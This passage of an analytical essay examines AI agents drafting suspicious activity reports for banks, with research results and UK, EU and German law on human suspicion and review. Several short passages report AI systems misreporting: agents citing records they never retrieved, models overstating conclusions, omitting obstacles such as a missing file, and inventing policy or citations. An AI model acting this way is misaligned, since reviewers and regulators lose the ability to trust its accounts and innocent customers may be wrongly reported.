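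However, nobody measured any time. With the same conversion, the worst possible rating would count as a 20% saving. A rating of 3.06 is almost exactly the middle of the scale, so the investigators seem to have found the drafts moderately useful. The rating of 5 for detecting odd locations was likewise reported as "perfect accuracy", although it is only the raters' opinion.

Co-Investigator AI is one of the better-known systems in a field with little evidence. Most published research on investigating agents covers just three systems, including this one. In *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, Gabani (2026) reviewed 18 sources on language models in fraud detection and investigation and found only three with evidence from human users.

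### A report "ready for submission"

Axelsen, Licht and Damsgaard (2025), in *Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance*, went further towards automatic filing. They worked with a Danish start-up applying for a licence to provide crypto-asset services. Their prototype covers everything from checking new customers to writing the report, and they designed it so that a human would not be the main counterpart in every decision.

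A test of the system on 816,227 sales of digital game items from the marketplace OpenSea produced about three million alerts. In the published sample case, two crypto wallets had traded items back and forth for 30 days at $60 to $65 each, and the buyer's wallet was new. The system flagged this as possible wash trading, in which colluding parties fake sales to make an item look popular, and generated a report that it labeled "ready for submission to the FIU".

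The output notes that the prices were below the threshold for identity checks, but this could be a sign of evasion or simply what the item costs. The system offers no innocent explanation for the trades, such as two friends passing an item between them. It also recommends possible action against the buyer's wallet but not the seller's, although both took part in the same trades.

Axelsen and colleagues tested their system's design and explanations. Compliance staff reviewed the reports against the Danish FIU's template for a good notification and found them useful. This shows that the reports look right, but the study did not test whether the suspicions about customers were accurate.

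The prototype takes under a minute per case. Axelsen and colleagues compare this with FinCEN's 1.98 hours and estimate that compliance effort could fall by more than 98%. They then imagine a game studio with 450,000 alerts a year and a compliance team of six to eight people. If eight people tried to read every alert, each would have about two minutes per alert:

8 × 1,875 working hours × 60 / 450,000 = 2 minutes

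Axelsen and colleagues see compliance officers as "curators of edge cases" who would not read everything. They concede that fully replacing human oversight is unrealistic for now, partly because errors build up over long chains of steps. In their test, a general risk threshold sent few cases onward. Most alerts at such a studio would therefore end without a person having seen them, as the groups below 20 points did at Bank of America.

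### What banks and researchers have measured

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority's *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry* (2025) describes trials at ten banks under the regulator's supervision. Language models cut the time for preparing suspicious transaction reports and case narratives by 30% to 80%, but the summary of results doesn't include how many errors the drafts contained or how much staff changed them. One bank took a cautious approach in its trial of fraud investigation reports. It separated extracting facts from the sources from writing the report, and used the language model mainly for extraction, where it expected more consistent results.

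*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that OCBC, a bank in Singapore, ran for a month to find money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to pass on stolen money. A statistical model scores customers on 280 features, and a second program picks out the ten that affected each score most. A language model then explains those ten to an analyst, who makes the decision. The explanation doesn't go to the police.

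Analysts confirmed mules in 89% of these alerts, compared with 61% under the old rules. Much of the improvement probably comes from the better statistical model. But the analysts received the machine's list of red flags with each alert, so their agreement isn't an independent check on the machine's judgment.

Before choosing a language model, OCBC had evaluators rate three models' explanations of 20 alerts without knowing which model wrote each one. The top-rated model, GPT-OSS-120B, averaged 4.20 out of 5 for factual accuracy but only 2.90 for completeness. Some of the models' explanations overstated a feature's influence on the alert's score tenfold.

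All 20 alerts concerned confirmed mules, so the test couldn't show what the models write about innocent people. Their instructions are some indication, since the models were asked for "red flags that explain why the case has its current risk score" and never for reasons to doubt it. A high recent transaction value counts against the customer in one published example, and a low total value does in the other. The first example also treats an "entity" that has existed for over 32 years as a possible attempt to misuse established accounts. The 32 years may just be the customer's age, since the statistical model's most influential feature is the number of days since birth. Analysts confirmed both customers as mules, but these reasons would also fit many innocent people.

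Better design can remove many of the obvious errors. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) tested a language model mainly on artificial alerts modelled on a real bank's data. They tried it alone, then with a search tool that supplied numbered evidence, then with further checks.

| | Model alone | With evidence search | With search and further checks |
|---|---|---|---|
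| Wrong amounts, dates or order of events | 11% | 6% | 3% |
| Invented bank policy | 14% | 5% | 2% |
| Citations to evidence that doesn't exist | 38% | 4% | 2% |
| Sentences that the cited evidence supports | 54% | 83% | 88% |

The further checks remove an important piece of evidence and run the model again. If the conclusion and the reasons stay the same, the model wasn't relying on that evidence. Even the full system failed to adjust properly in about a quarter of these tests. It caught 75% of the suspicious alerts, and 53% of the alerts it escalated were suspicious. This is respectable for sorting a queue, but a bank that filed on every escalation would report nearly as many innocent customers as suspicious ones.

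Newer agents also differ greatly in how they use evidence. *ABF-Bench* (2026) tested agents on tracing payments through blockchains, with instructions to cite only records they had retrieved. Anthropic's Claude Code broke this rule in 29 of 31 runs, and OpenAI's Codex broke it in two. Most of the records Claude Code cited did support its claims, but a reviewer who sees a citation will assume the agent has read the record.

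*Not Until the Evidence Says So* (2026) tested AI investigators on 64 cases. GPT-6 Sol identified the cause in 91% of cases and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 89%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash overstated its conclusions in 55% of cases, compared with 5% for GPT-6 Sol. These rates may not carry over to bank alerts, but a bank that chose a model only by how often it reached the right answer could easily end up with one that often overstates its conclusions.

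### A correct draft about an innocent customer

A draft can mislead the person who approves it even if it contains no errors. Suppose the restaurant owner from the earlier example has made the same three cash deposits, totaling $28,200, every week for four weeks. This example is invented, but a bank might well hold facts like these.

| Fact | Where the bank keeps it | In the draft? |
|---|---|---|
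| She deposited about $113,000 in cash in four weeks, always less than $10,000 at a time | Transaction records | Yes |
| She told the bank to expect about $60,000 in cash a month | Account-opening form from 2021 | Yes |
| In spring the bank lent her money to double the number of tables | Loan file | No |
| Her insurer covers no more than $10,000 of cash on the premises | Certificate scanned into the loan file | No |

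The agent can search the transaction records and the account-opening form, but it has no permission to open the loan file. It writes this draft:

> Over four weeks the customer deposited about $113,000 in cash, nearly twice the monthly amount she had told the bank to expect. Every deposit was below $10,000. Available records showed no business reason for the increase or for the size of the deposits. This activity is consistent with structuring.

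The reviewer compares the figures with the transaction records, finds that they match, and approves the report. The third sentence is also literally true, because the agent didn't have access to the loan file. The draft would pass a check for invented facts. But the reviewer doesn't see the loan, which explains why she has more cash, or the insurance limit, which explains why she never deposits more than $10,000.

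The reviewer could have asked what the agent failed to open, but nothing in the draft prompted him to, and current models may not volunteer such gaps. OpenAI (2026), in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported that in two tests its new models more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding agent substantially reduced these omissions, so a bank that knew to add similar instructions could probably reduce them too.

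By the time a reviewer sees the draft, the agent has made most of the decision by choosing which records to search and when to stop. The reviewer then judges only whether the draft follows from the evidence in it, which is easier than deciding whether the bank should suspect the customer. In the traditional process, someone decides that a case deserves a report before writing it, but the agent writes the report before anyone has decided. The reviewer can approve it with a click, while rejecting it means going back to the records and perhaps justifying a decision not to file. Automation bias also pushes the reviewer toward approval, as does the bank's greater fear of missing a criminal than of filing an unnecessary report.

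An officer who approves a human investigator's recommendation also sees only the evidence the investigator selected, so this problem is older than AI. But the investigator knows which records he read and which he didn't open, such as the loan file, and the officer can ask him about them. If an agent did the investigation, nobody at the bank knows which records it didn't open unless they read its search log.

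Some safeguards against invented facts make the problem worse by tying the narrative to whatever raised the alert. *SCAFDS* (2026) proposes deleting any statement about a suspicious transaction unless the detection model's scores support it. This is a good defence against invention, but a loan file that the model didn't use has no score, so the narrative can explain only why the model flagged the transaction.

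Torres and colleagues' system has a more useful safeguard. Its output must list contradicting and missing evidence separately from supporting evidence. In the restaurant owner's case, a line reading "loan file: not opened" would probably be enough to make a competent reviewer check the file.

### What the police want to read

Tax investigators in large districts download thousands of SARs each month and have to sort them quickly. Maisha Horton, a tax investigator, told Adams and Reese that the most helpful reports "tell a story". A complete form whose only explanation is "suspected money laundering" is of little use to her.

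She advises banks to set out a timeline and explain how the activity departs from the business the customer described. She also advises them to repeat account numbers and other identifiers in the narrative, because investigators search its text, to save video and other evidence that might soon disappear, and to note briefly what they considered before deciding to file. Her agency expects a bank to show it where to begin, not to complete the investigation.

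A language model can do most of this work well, including repetitive tasks such as typing account numbers. The difficulty is the note on what the bank considered. When a person had to write the note, it was some evidence that they had thought about the case. A model can write that the bank "considered seasonal trade and found it unlikely" as easily as it can leave the sentence out, so a detective reading the report can't tell whether anyone did consider it.

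A well-written narrative is also less informative when every report has one. Investigators now use the quality of the narrative to decide which reports deserve attention, and as Horton puts it, "if everything is important, then nothing is important". A bank could help by stating in the narrative which records the agent searched and which ones a person opened.

*Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) recommends that when a language model invents a detail in a witness statement and someone corrects it in time, the police should still list the faulty draft in the schedule of unused material, the record of what they hold but don't rely on in court. Banks would also benefit from keeping first drafts, because they could then count how often reviewers change a draft and how often they reject its conclusion. No bank seems to have published either figure.

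### Are human investigators any better?

Human drafts leave things out too, and most are short. Naik and colleagues point out that human narratives vary with the writer's experience and are prone to omissions and misreadings. A reviewer with 20 minutes for the restaurant owner's case might not open the loan file either, while an agent with permission to open it would do so every time if the bank instructed it to.

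This is a strong reply, and it may well be right for routine cases. Settling the matter would require a study that gives the same alerts to investigators and to agents with reviewers, including many alerts about customers the bank should not report, and compares their decisions. Nobody seems to have published one. Banks can't easily judge by results either, as Choong and colleagues note.

Software is also easier than people to test for omissions and bias. One of the Hong Kong banks used a language model to analyse all of its case narratives, having previously checked only a sample. Fu, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AMLBench*, built a test from 24 real laundering cases and about five million transfers of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The test records every search an agent makes, so a tester can see which trails the agent followed and which it ignored, whereas human investigators leave no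 such record of what they overlooked.

A bank could build a similar test from its own files, using cases where the answer is known, as the tests for detection dogs do. It would give the agent the records from old alerts that investigators closed because they had found an innocent explanation, then count how often the agent's draft includes that explanation. The test would miss any that the investigators never found, but it would cover customers with innocent explanations, whom the tests at OCBC and of Co-Investigator AI left out.

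The reviewers need testing as well. A bank could occasionally, without warning, give them a draft that deliberately omits a known innocent explanation and check whether they notice. If they approve nearly all of these drafts, the bank is in practice filing automatically, even if it describes the process as human review.

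## What British and European law require of a person

A bank's location partly determines whether a reviewer who approves nearly every draft is enough. Under US law, the test is whether the bank had reason to suspect the customer, and the law doesn't specify who must form that suspicion. British law treats suspicion as a state of mind, so a person must actually suspect the customer. The European Union has listed the automated decisions in which a person must intervene, and reporting a customer is not among them.

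### Suspicion as a state of mind

The British rules are part of the criminal law. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, it is an offence to transfer criminal property or help someone else keep it. Property counts as criminal only if it comes from crime and the person handling it knows or suspects that it does. This matters to banks because their ordinary business is keeping and transferring other people's property. A bank that transfers a thief's stolen money commits an offence if it suspects where the money came from, but not if it suspects nothing.

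The bank can protect itself by reporting the customer and asking for consent to go ahead. The authorities then have seven working days to refuse. If they refuse, the bank must hold the money for another 31 days, which a court can extend by up to 186 days. If nobody has obtained an order freezing the account by then, the bank must do what the customer asked. The bank commits a further offence, called tipping off, if it tells the customer about the report in a way likely to harm an investigation.

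Employees report their suspicions to a nominated officer, whom the bank appoints to decide which ones to pass on to the National Crime Agency. The agency took over from the Serious Organised Crime Agency (SOCA) in 2013.

The usual definition of suspicion comes from a 2006 Court of Appeal case, *Regina v Hilda Gondwe Da Silva*. Da Silva's husband managed coffee bars at a London railway station and claimed wages for people who didn't work there. The money went into her bank accounts, and a jury convicted her of helping him keep it while suspecting where it came from. The trial judge had told the jury that any "inkling or fleeting thought" would do. The Court of Appeal thought this wording was liable to mislead, but it let the conviction stand. It held that a person suspects something if they think there is a "more than fanciful" possibility that it is true. A vague feeling of unease is not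 enough, but the person doesn't need reasonable grounds.

This is a very low standard. The hypothetical software described earlier is right about one in twelve of the customers it flags. A chance of 8% is surely more than fanciful, so a reviewer who knows and believes that figure suspects every flagged customer before opening a file. British law requires a person to think about the customer, but that thinking can be brief and badly informed.

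The court did allow for someone who suspects and then, on reflection, honestly dismisses the suspicion. Much of the work of reviewing alerts involves doing this, as when a reviewer thinks the restaurant owner may be avoiding a reporting threshold, then finds her insurance certificate and stops suspecting her.

Separate offences in the 2002 Act punish bank staff who fail to report, even if they only had reasonable grounds to suspect. A good alert could supply those grounds even if nobody suspected anything, much as in the United States. But an alert that nobody has read is a weak justification for delaying a payment. If nobody at the bank suspects that the money comes from crime, it isn't criminal property in the bank's hands, so the transfer would be legal and the bank ought to make it. On this reading, a British bank has more need of a person who actually suspects something when it blocks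 a payment than when it files a report.

### A customer who demanded proof

A dispute between HSBC and Jayesh Shah, a businessman with interests in Zimbabwe, tested how a bank proves its suspicion. In September 2006 Shah told HSBC's private bank in London to send about $28.8 million to another bank. HSBC had reported him to the Serious Organised Crime Agency, and replied that it couldn't make the transfer because it was complying with its legal obligations. The agency consented on 2 October, and the money left the next day.

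HSBC held up three more of Shah's payments over the next five months. One was for only $7,282.50, which he owed a former employee. According to Shah, the former employee told the Zimbabwean police that Shah was suspected of money laundering, and the authorities there seized Shah's investments. He sued HSBC for more than $300 million.

According to the Court of Appeal's *Shah & Anor v HSBC Private Bank (UK) Ltd* (2010), Shah argued that any suspicion the bank had would have been irrational, mistaken and caused by its own negligence, though he didn't accuse it of bad faith. He also argued that a suspicion generated automatically, for example by a computer program, wouldn't be a human being's suspicion and so would fall outside the Act.

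HSBC's solicitor answered with a written statement that at least three employees had suspected each transaction, including someone in the office that sends the reports. A High Court judge accepted the statement in 2009, rejected all four arguments and dismissed most of the case without a trial.

The Court of Appeal agreed that the four arguments should not proceed. Lord Justice Longmore wrote that the law on automation might be "less clear in theory", but that it was almost impossible to imagine a report reaching SOCA without human input. The solicitor's evidence ruled that out in this case anyway.

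A customer did argue this point, but the court decided it on the facts, without ruling on whether a machine's output could ever count as suspicion. The court's factual assumption also soon became outdated, since an American bank proposed reports with no human investigation only nine years later. *Da Silva* defines suspicion by what a person thinks, so an alert that nobody reads probably doesn't qualify.

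Shah still won the appeal, because the judges held that HSBC had to prove its suspicion. A customer whose bank ignores his instructions appears to have a strong claim, and the bank's suspicion is its defence. A solicitor's statement about unnamed colleagues wasn't enough to avoid a trial. Longmore thought accepting it would let every bank refuse instructions without any court looking into the matter.

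Proving suspicion isn't very hard, however. In an earlier case, *K Ltd v National Westminster Bank*, Longmore wrote that cross-examining a bank employee would be almost pointless, since a judge would very probably believe anyone who confirmed that he had a suspicion. In *Shah* he explained that he had meant urgent hearings, where the rule against tipping off matters most.

The parties then argued over documents. HSBC handed over anonymised copies of its internal memoranda. In 2011 the Court of Appeal thought this was more than the law required, according to Clifford Chance's *Suspicious Minds* (2011). A bank has to disclose enough to show that it had the necessary suspicion when it made the report, and how much is enough depends on the case.

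The trial ran, with breaks, from November 2011 to March 2012. The central figure was Mr Wrigley, to whom the group's reporting officer had delegated the role of nominated officer. According to a summary on the legal site Mondaq, the judge criticised HSBC for not documenting the appointment properly but found that Wrigley had made the reporting decisions himself and exercised independent judgement. The case therefore depended on whether Wrigley had been suspicious. The judge accepted that the bank had suspected Shah, and he dismissed the whole claim (Macfarlanes, *Suspicious minds*, 2012). He held that a bank's contract with its customer contains an unwritten term allowing it to refuse a payment while it suspects money laundering and waits for consent.

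HSBC had to defend an identifiable officer's state of mind in court more than five years later. A bank that let software file the report and block the payment would have no such officer to call as a witness.

### Could software learn to suspect?

Rob Gruppetta was head of the financial crime department at the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, when he gave the speech *Using artificial intelligence to keep criminal funds out of the financial system* (Gruppetta, 2017). He observed that the law expects a bank to act on a suspicion even when it is pure intuition. But few customers of a big bank ever meet an employee who could have such an intuition, so he asked whether software could learn it, or could notice things people miss.

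He preferred to judge systems mainly by their results, with the usual testing and governance, because he thought that insisting on seeing inside a model would amount to banning the kinds of AI that don't allow it. He also didn't want banks to keep running old systems beside better new ones. But he said that a person would have to make the final decision on whether to pass intelligence to the authorities, because software produces probabilities rather than certainties.

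This reason is weak because suspicion under *Da Silva* is itself only a belief that something is possible, so an investigator deals in probabilities too. Gruppetta could have given the better reason that the Act refers to what people know and suspect. An official's speech doesn't bind a court, but banks can learn from it what their regulator expects.

The law he was describing has changed little on this point. In 2019 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform in England and Wales, recommended keeping suspicion as the threshold and providing official guidance on its meaning. *Managing AI risk in divergent regulatory landscape*, a paper from the British banks' trade body UK Finance, reports that firms often run the same vendor's platform in several countries and are reconsidering this as British and EU rules diverge.

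### Article 76, clause by clause

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) will replace differing national laws with one set of rules. It applies from 10 July 2027 (Tozsa, 2025). A bank will have to report a sum of any size if it "knows, suspects or has reasonable grounds to suspect" a link to crime. The last phrase is objective, so the duty doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind.

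Article 76(5) allows banks to take decisions by automated processes, including AI, on three conditions.

The decision may use only data the bank obtained under the regulation's chapter on customer due diligence (the checks on who customers are and what they do with their accounts). Certain decisions also need "meaningful human intervention" to make sure they are accurate and appropriate. The customer may obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except in relation to a suspicion report.

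| What the software decides | Must a person intervene? | Can the customer get an explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| To open, refuse or close an account | Yes | Yes, but not about any report |
| To carry out or refuse a one-off transaction for someone with no account | Yes | Yes, but not about any report |
| To tighten or relax the checks on a customer | Yes | Yes, but not about any report |
| To hold an account holder's payment because of a suspicion | Not listed | Not about the report |
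| To report a customer | Not listed | No |
| To close an alert without a report | Not listed | No, since the bank may not reveal that it assessed her |

Read literally, the article lets software report the restaurant owner to the authorities but not close her account. The list protects people from decisions they would notice anyway, but not from a secret report, which they can't contest.

The exception in the last condition suggests that the drafters expected automated reports, because there would be little need to exempt a report from explanation and challenge if it could never be an automated decision. But the drafters may only have wanted to stop customers from discovering a report by asking why their account was closed.

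Other articles suggest that the drafters pictured people doing this work. Article 69 makes the bank's compliance officer responsible for sending reports, and it protects that officer and other staff involved in reporting from retaliation. But an officer can "transmit" a report without having judged it, so a bank could have its software send reports in the officer's name and say that it had complied.

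The limit on data may be the bigger obstacle. Article 69 requires a bank to assess transactions against any relevant fact it possesses. The restaurant owner's insurance certificate is in her loan file, which the bank compiled to decide on a loan, not for due diligence. If Article 76 covers decisions to report, software that takes them may not use the certificate, although the bank has to consider it, so only a person could comply with both articles. That would be an odd result for a clause meant to protect privacy, and no court has considered it. A bank could probably avoid the problem by asking about insurance during its due diligence.

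The omission of reports looks stranger beside Article 75, which lets banks share information about high-risk customers with one another. They may share an AI system's output only if there was "adequate human oversight", but the regulation doesn't expressly require such oversight before a bank sends the same output to the FIU.

The bank must also keep a record of each assessment, including the information it considered, whether or not it files a report. The regulation doesn't make clear whether a discarded alert counts as an assessment. If it does, European banks will at least have to keep a record of the alerts that their software closes.

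### When a score counts as a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, may fill the gap. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards.

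The EU's Court of Justice widened the article's reach in December 2023 in the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA told her only the score and roughly how such scores work, and said the decision was the lender's. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could deny having decided anything, and the lender could say it didn't know how the score was calculated.

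By the same reasoning, if a bank's reviewers nearly always follow the software's score, a court could treat the score as the decision. The reviewer's sign-off would then not take the bank outside Article 22.

But the article applies only to decisions with serious effects, and it is unclear whether a report has any, since many reports simply stay in a database. However, a bank must hold a transaction it suspects until it has filed a report, and can then proceed only if it hears nothing from the FIU for three working days. A restaurant that can't pay its suppliers during that time has a good argument that the decision affected it significantly.

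If a report does fall under Article 22, Article 76(5) appears to be the law that authorises it. In *SCHUFA* the court said that the safeguards in such a law must include at least the rights to human intervention, to put one's own view and to contest the decision. Article 76(5) provides none of these for reports. EU law allows legislators to restrict such rights to fight crime if the restriction is necessary and proportionate. The need for secrecy is a fair reason to deny customers an explanation, but it does not justify leaving out human review, because a reviewer can check a report in secret.

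Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but relaxed it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Companies may now automate most decisions the article covers, as long as people can ask for a human to look at them afterwards, though someone who doesn't know about a report can't request a review.

### What the AI Act leaves out

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee such a system, understand its limits and stay alert to automation bias. These duties probably don't apply to banks' monitoring software, because the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't mention anti-money-laundering systems, as UK Finance points out. The list includes software that scores people's creditworthiness, but that entry exempts software for detecting financial fraud.

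A recital, an explanatory statement at the start of the Act, also says that the systems FIUs use for administrative analysis under the money-laundering rules shouldn't count as high-risk law enforcement tools. A report could therefore pass from a bank's model to an FIU's model without Article 14 applying to either.

The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay makes little difference to software that isn't on the list.

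One of the Act's outright bans, which has applied since February 2025, is more relevant to banks. *Monitoring fraud under the Artificial Intelligence Act*, from the Polish legal site In Principle, explains that nobody may use AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. A company that does so risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover. The ban exempts AI that supports a human assessment already based on objective facts about a crime.

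Most transaction monitoring is based on what customers have done with their money, so the ban probably does not cover it. A model that relied mainly on customers' ages, jobs and nationalities would be more likely to fall under the ban. The bank's natural defence would be that the model only supported a human assessment, but the bank would lose that defence if it removed the human.

### Passengers and police files

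The clearest European ruling on human review is *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), which concerns air passenger data. Airlines must send this data to national units, whose computers compare it with police databases and with criteria for spotting unknown suspects. In June 2022, the Court of Justice upheld the scheme but interpreted it strictly.

A person must individually review every automated match before the unit passes it on. The court noted that in 2018 and 2019 these reviews cleared at least five of every six people the computers had flagged. This is one of the few published measurements of what human reviewers add to such a system. It doesn't show that the reviewers were always right, and some of the computers' errors were presumably confused names, which are easier to spot than an innocent reason for depositing cash.

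The court also required the units to have clear, objective criteria for the review, and the authorities to give the reviewer's conclusion priority over the computer's. It barred them from using machine learning that changes its own criteria without human intervention, partly because people might then be unable to tell why the program had picked someone out. Many banks' models would have difficulty meeting that last condition.

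The ruling binds the state units that handle passenger data, not banks. But the law also requires banks to search everyone's data, and they pass the results to the state. A customer's lawyer could reasonably argue that fundamental rights require the same review of bank reports. The EU could answer that most of a customer's data stays with her own bank, which needs it anyway, whereas the passenger units collect data on everyone who flies.

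In February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled against laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let the police combine their databases and analyse them automatically. Hesse used software from the American company Palantir to do this. The court treated the analysis as a separate intrusion from collecting the data, because it can generate new knowledge about people. More intrusive methods need stronger justification, and the judges were especially wary of self-learning systems and of software that rates how dangerous someone is.

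This ruling applies less directly to banks than the passenger case does. It requires legislators to limit which data the police may analyse, by what methods and for what purposes, but not to have a person review each result. It also binds the state, not private companies. A customer could try to challenge the law that makes banks monitor her, but from July 2027 that law will be an EU regulation, which only the Court of Justice can strike down.

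### The dispute over human oversight

Brewczyńska's *Combatting financial crime with AI* (2026) argues that the drafters of the money-laundering rules and of the AI Act worked in parallel with limited coordination, which led to inconsistencies on basic matters such as what an AI system is, how risky it is and what human oversight means. She is concerned that people may lose human rights protections that the AI Act would otherwise give them.

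Article 75 of the money-laundering regulation requires "adequate human oversight", while Article 76 requires "meaningful human intervention". A compliance officer can't tell from these phrases whether a reviewer with 20 minutes and no access to the loan file would meet either requirement. The AI Act has a detailed article on oversight, but it probably doesn't apply to software that files suspicious activity reports. The money-laundering regulation cites the AI Act as "Regulation (EU) 2024/xxx" because the Act didn't yet have a number. The placeholder is harmless, but it suggests that the two drafting teams had barely consulted each other.

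Roussos and Hajduk (2025) are more hopeful about the technology. In *Harnessing AI for AML/CFT*, they write that AI can automatically create suspicion reports and submit them to the authorities, which speeds up reporting and reduces the workload of compliance staff. They don't discuss whether a person must approve such a report, although elsewhere they describe a human operator reviewing each flagged activity.

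They ask whether banks may train AI on customers' data. They conclude that a bank can't justify this by its legal duty to fight money laundering, since no EU law requires banks to use AI. The bank has to show that its legitimate interests outweigh the harm to customers. The harms they list are frozen accounts, delayed payments, damaged reputations and possible discrimination, and they want closer human review of false positives. They also suggest letting customers opt out of having their data used for training. That seems generous, because launderers would have the most reason to opt out, and the model would then learn less about them.

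Their argument also weakens a defence of automatic filing. A bank can't say the law forced it to leave a decision to software, because a person could have made that decision.

Others put more weight on what banks lose by being careful. *Legal implications of automated suspicious transaction monitoring* (Turksen et al.) discusses how enforcement against banks hinders new technology. Eurofi's *AML challenges raised by AI, crypto and digital technologies* (2026) argues that fighting financial crime takes more than following rules, and that automated tools can make banks better at identifying risks. These are good arguments for better alerts, but they don't establish that human review of the alerts is unnecessary.

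Regulators keep asking for human oversight. Malta's financial regulator, the MFSA, says in *The Role of Technology in Enhancing Financial Crime Prevention* that firms must understand their systems' limits and ensure that oversight is meaningful. A critic writing on Verfassungsblog (2025), a constitutional law blog, doubts that people can provide such oversight. The critic argues that the AI Act expects almost superhuman abilities from the people who are supposed to monitor a system, interpret it and stop it in time, so oversight may become an empty formality.

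This is a serious objection to relying on human review, but it is much weaker for reporting than for tasks such as stopping a machine within seconds. A bank has days to decide on a report, and its reviewer can open the file or ask the customer a question. If the review is only a formality, the bank has probably given the reviewer too little time or information, and it can provide more of either.

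### Wrongly reported and never told

Suppose the restaurant owner banks in London and an alert about her is wrong. If the bank blocks a payment to her supplier, she will at least notice. She can sue, as Shah did. The bank must then prove that it suspected her, but not that its suspicion was correct or even reasonable, so her innocence won't win the case. SOCA told Shah's solicitors in June 2007 that he had not been under criminal investigation, but he still lost his case five years later.

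In *Shah & Anor v HSBC Private Bank (UK) Ltd* (2009), the High Court quoted Mr Justice Laddie, who had said in another case that an innocent company could suffer severe damage from a blocked account and get no compensation. It also quoted Lord Justice Ward, who thought that a legal challenge to the authorities' handling of a case was more often than not worthless in practice. The judges still applied the Act because Parliament had chosen to accept this harm. Since 2015 the Act has also ruled out civil liability for reports that banks make in good faith.

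Automation would strengthen her position in one respect, because if no employee had suspected her, the bank might be unable to prove its defence. She could then win the kind of claim that Shah lost.

She still couldn't find out what the report said. The Court of Appeal had earlier thought that Shah might eventually be entitled to more information. But after the trial, the High Court held that the bank didn't have to give him details of its reports, according to LCCSA's *(1) Jayesh Shah (2) Shaleetha Mahabeer v HSBC Private Bank (UK) Ltd* (2012). And if the bank reports her without blocking anything, she has no reason to go to court.

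She would be no better off in Lyon. Under the EU regulation, a bank that reports in good faith isn't liable, even if no crime took place, but the regulation doesn't define good faith for reports made by software. The bank must not tell her that it reported her or even that it assessed her transactions. If it closes her account, she can demand an explanation and challenge the closure, but the bank must leave any report out of its explanation.

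She can complain to her national data protection authority, which may be able to check records that she can't see. EU data protection law for the police provides for this indirect check, but whether that law covers an FIU depends on the country. The authority may tell her only that it has carried out the necessary checks, without saying whether it found or corrected anything.

The bank must keep a record of its assessment, which could help such an authority. The record should show what information the bank considered, and might show that nobody had opened her loan file. The bank must keep it for five years after she closes her account and then normally delete it. But she would have to suspect that a report existed before she asked anyone to look.

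## Germany's financial intelligence unit and machine filtering of reports

Banks in Germany send suspicious activity reports to the country's financial intelligence unit (FIU), a branch of the customs service based in Cologne. The unit receives far more reports than its staff can study, so it uses a filter to sort them by risk and select which ones people read. It began doing this before the law clearly allowed it.

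### More reports, few charges

Banks and other businesses sent the unit 59,845 reports in 2017 and 337,186 in 2022, according to FIU Deutschland's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2024*. Leffer and Sommerer wrongly date the second figure to 2021, but their count of about 1,100 judgments or indictments for 2022 is correct. They calculate that the unit passed about 52,000 of the 2022 reports, or 15%, to prosecutors.

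Prosecutors must tell the unit how the cases it sent them ended. The table shows how many of their replies concerned a charge, a judgment or a similar court decision.

| Year | Reports received | Replies from prosecutors | Charges and court decisions | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 337,186 | 19,636 | 1,058 | 5.4% |
| 2023 | 322,590 | 34,502 | 1,354 | 3.9% |
| 2024 | 265,708 | 41,821 | 1,625 | 3.9% |
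| 2025 | 374,693 | 41,743 | 1,669 | 4.0% |

Replies from prosecutors more than doubled between 2022 and 2024, while the charges and court decisions they reported rose by about half. The additional cases were probably weaker on average, although some replies may concern old files that prosecutors were clearing. Prosecutors had dropped the case in 96% of replies, though FIU Deutschland points out that the information may still have helped them pursue the crime that produced the money.

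Reports fell for two years because the unit and BaFin, the German financial regulator, published guidance on situations that banks need not report. In 2025 they rose by 41% to a record. The unit nevertheless sent out 24% fewer analyses, 67,024 in all, which it attributed to concentrating on riskier cases, according to PayTechLaw's *FIU Annual Report 2025*, a law blog's summary. (One analysis can combine several reports, so dividing one number by the other doesn't give the share that the unit passed on.)

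Much of the increase came from digital banks, whose reports tripled from 34,357 to 108,158, according to dpa-AFX's *Neobanken verstärkt im Visier von Betrügern*. The unit also named improved internal monitoring as a cause, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *Verdachtsmeldungen steigen 2025 um rund 41 Prozent auf 374.693* (2026), a company press release. Better software at the banks may therefore already be increasing the number of reports, even with people approving them.

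### What the filter does

The unit had 587 employees, including managers and technicians, for those 374,693 reports, or about 640 reports per employee. According to Leffer and Sommerer, German law in principle required the unit to examine every report. It instead adopted what it called a risk-based approach, examining only reports with certain features. Banks also follow a risk-based approach, but the law requires them to, whereas the unit chose its own.

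A report now goes through roughly these steps:

1. It arrives electronically. Since March 2026 the system has rejected any report with a mandatory field missing.
2. Software compares it with other data and checks it against the unit's risk criteria.
3. If it meets the criteria, it goes to an analyst, who can ask banks and foreign FIUs for more information and send the findings to prosecutors or other authorities.
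4. If it doesn't, it stays in a pool. Nobody reads it unless new information, such as another bank's report, matches it.

Prosecutors in Osnabrück investigated officials at the unit for obstruction of justice because its selectiveness meant that reports were reaching the police late or not at all. The investigation was public by July 2020, and the prosecutors dropped it in May 2023. The federal data protection commissioner also objected that the unit had no legal basis for filtering personal data by machine.

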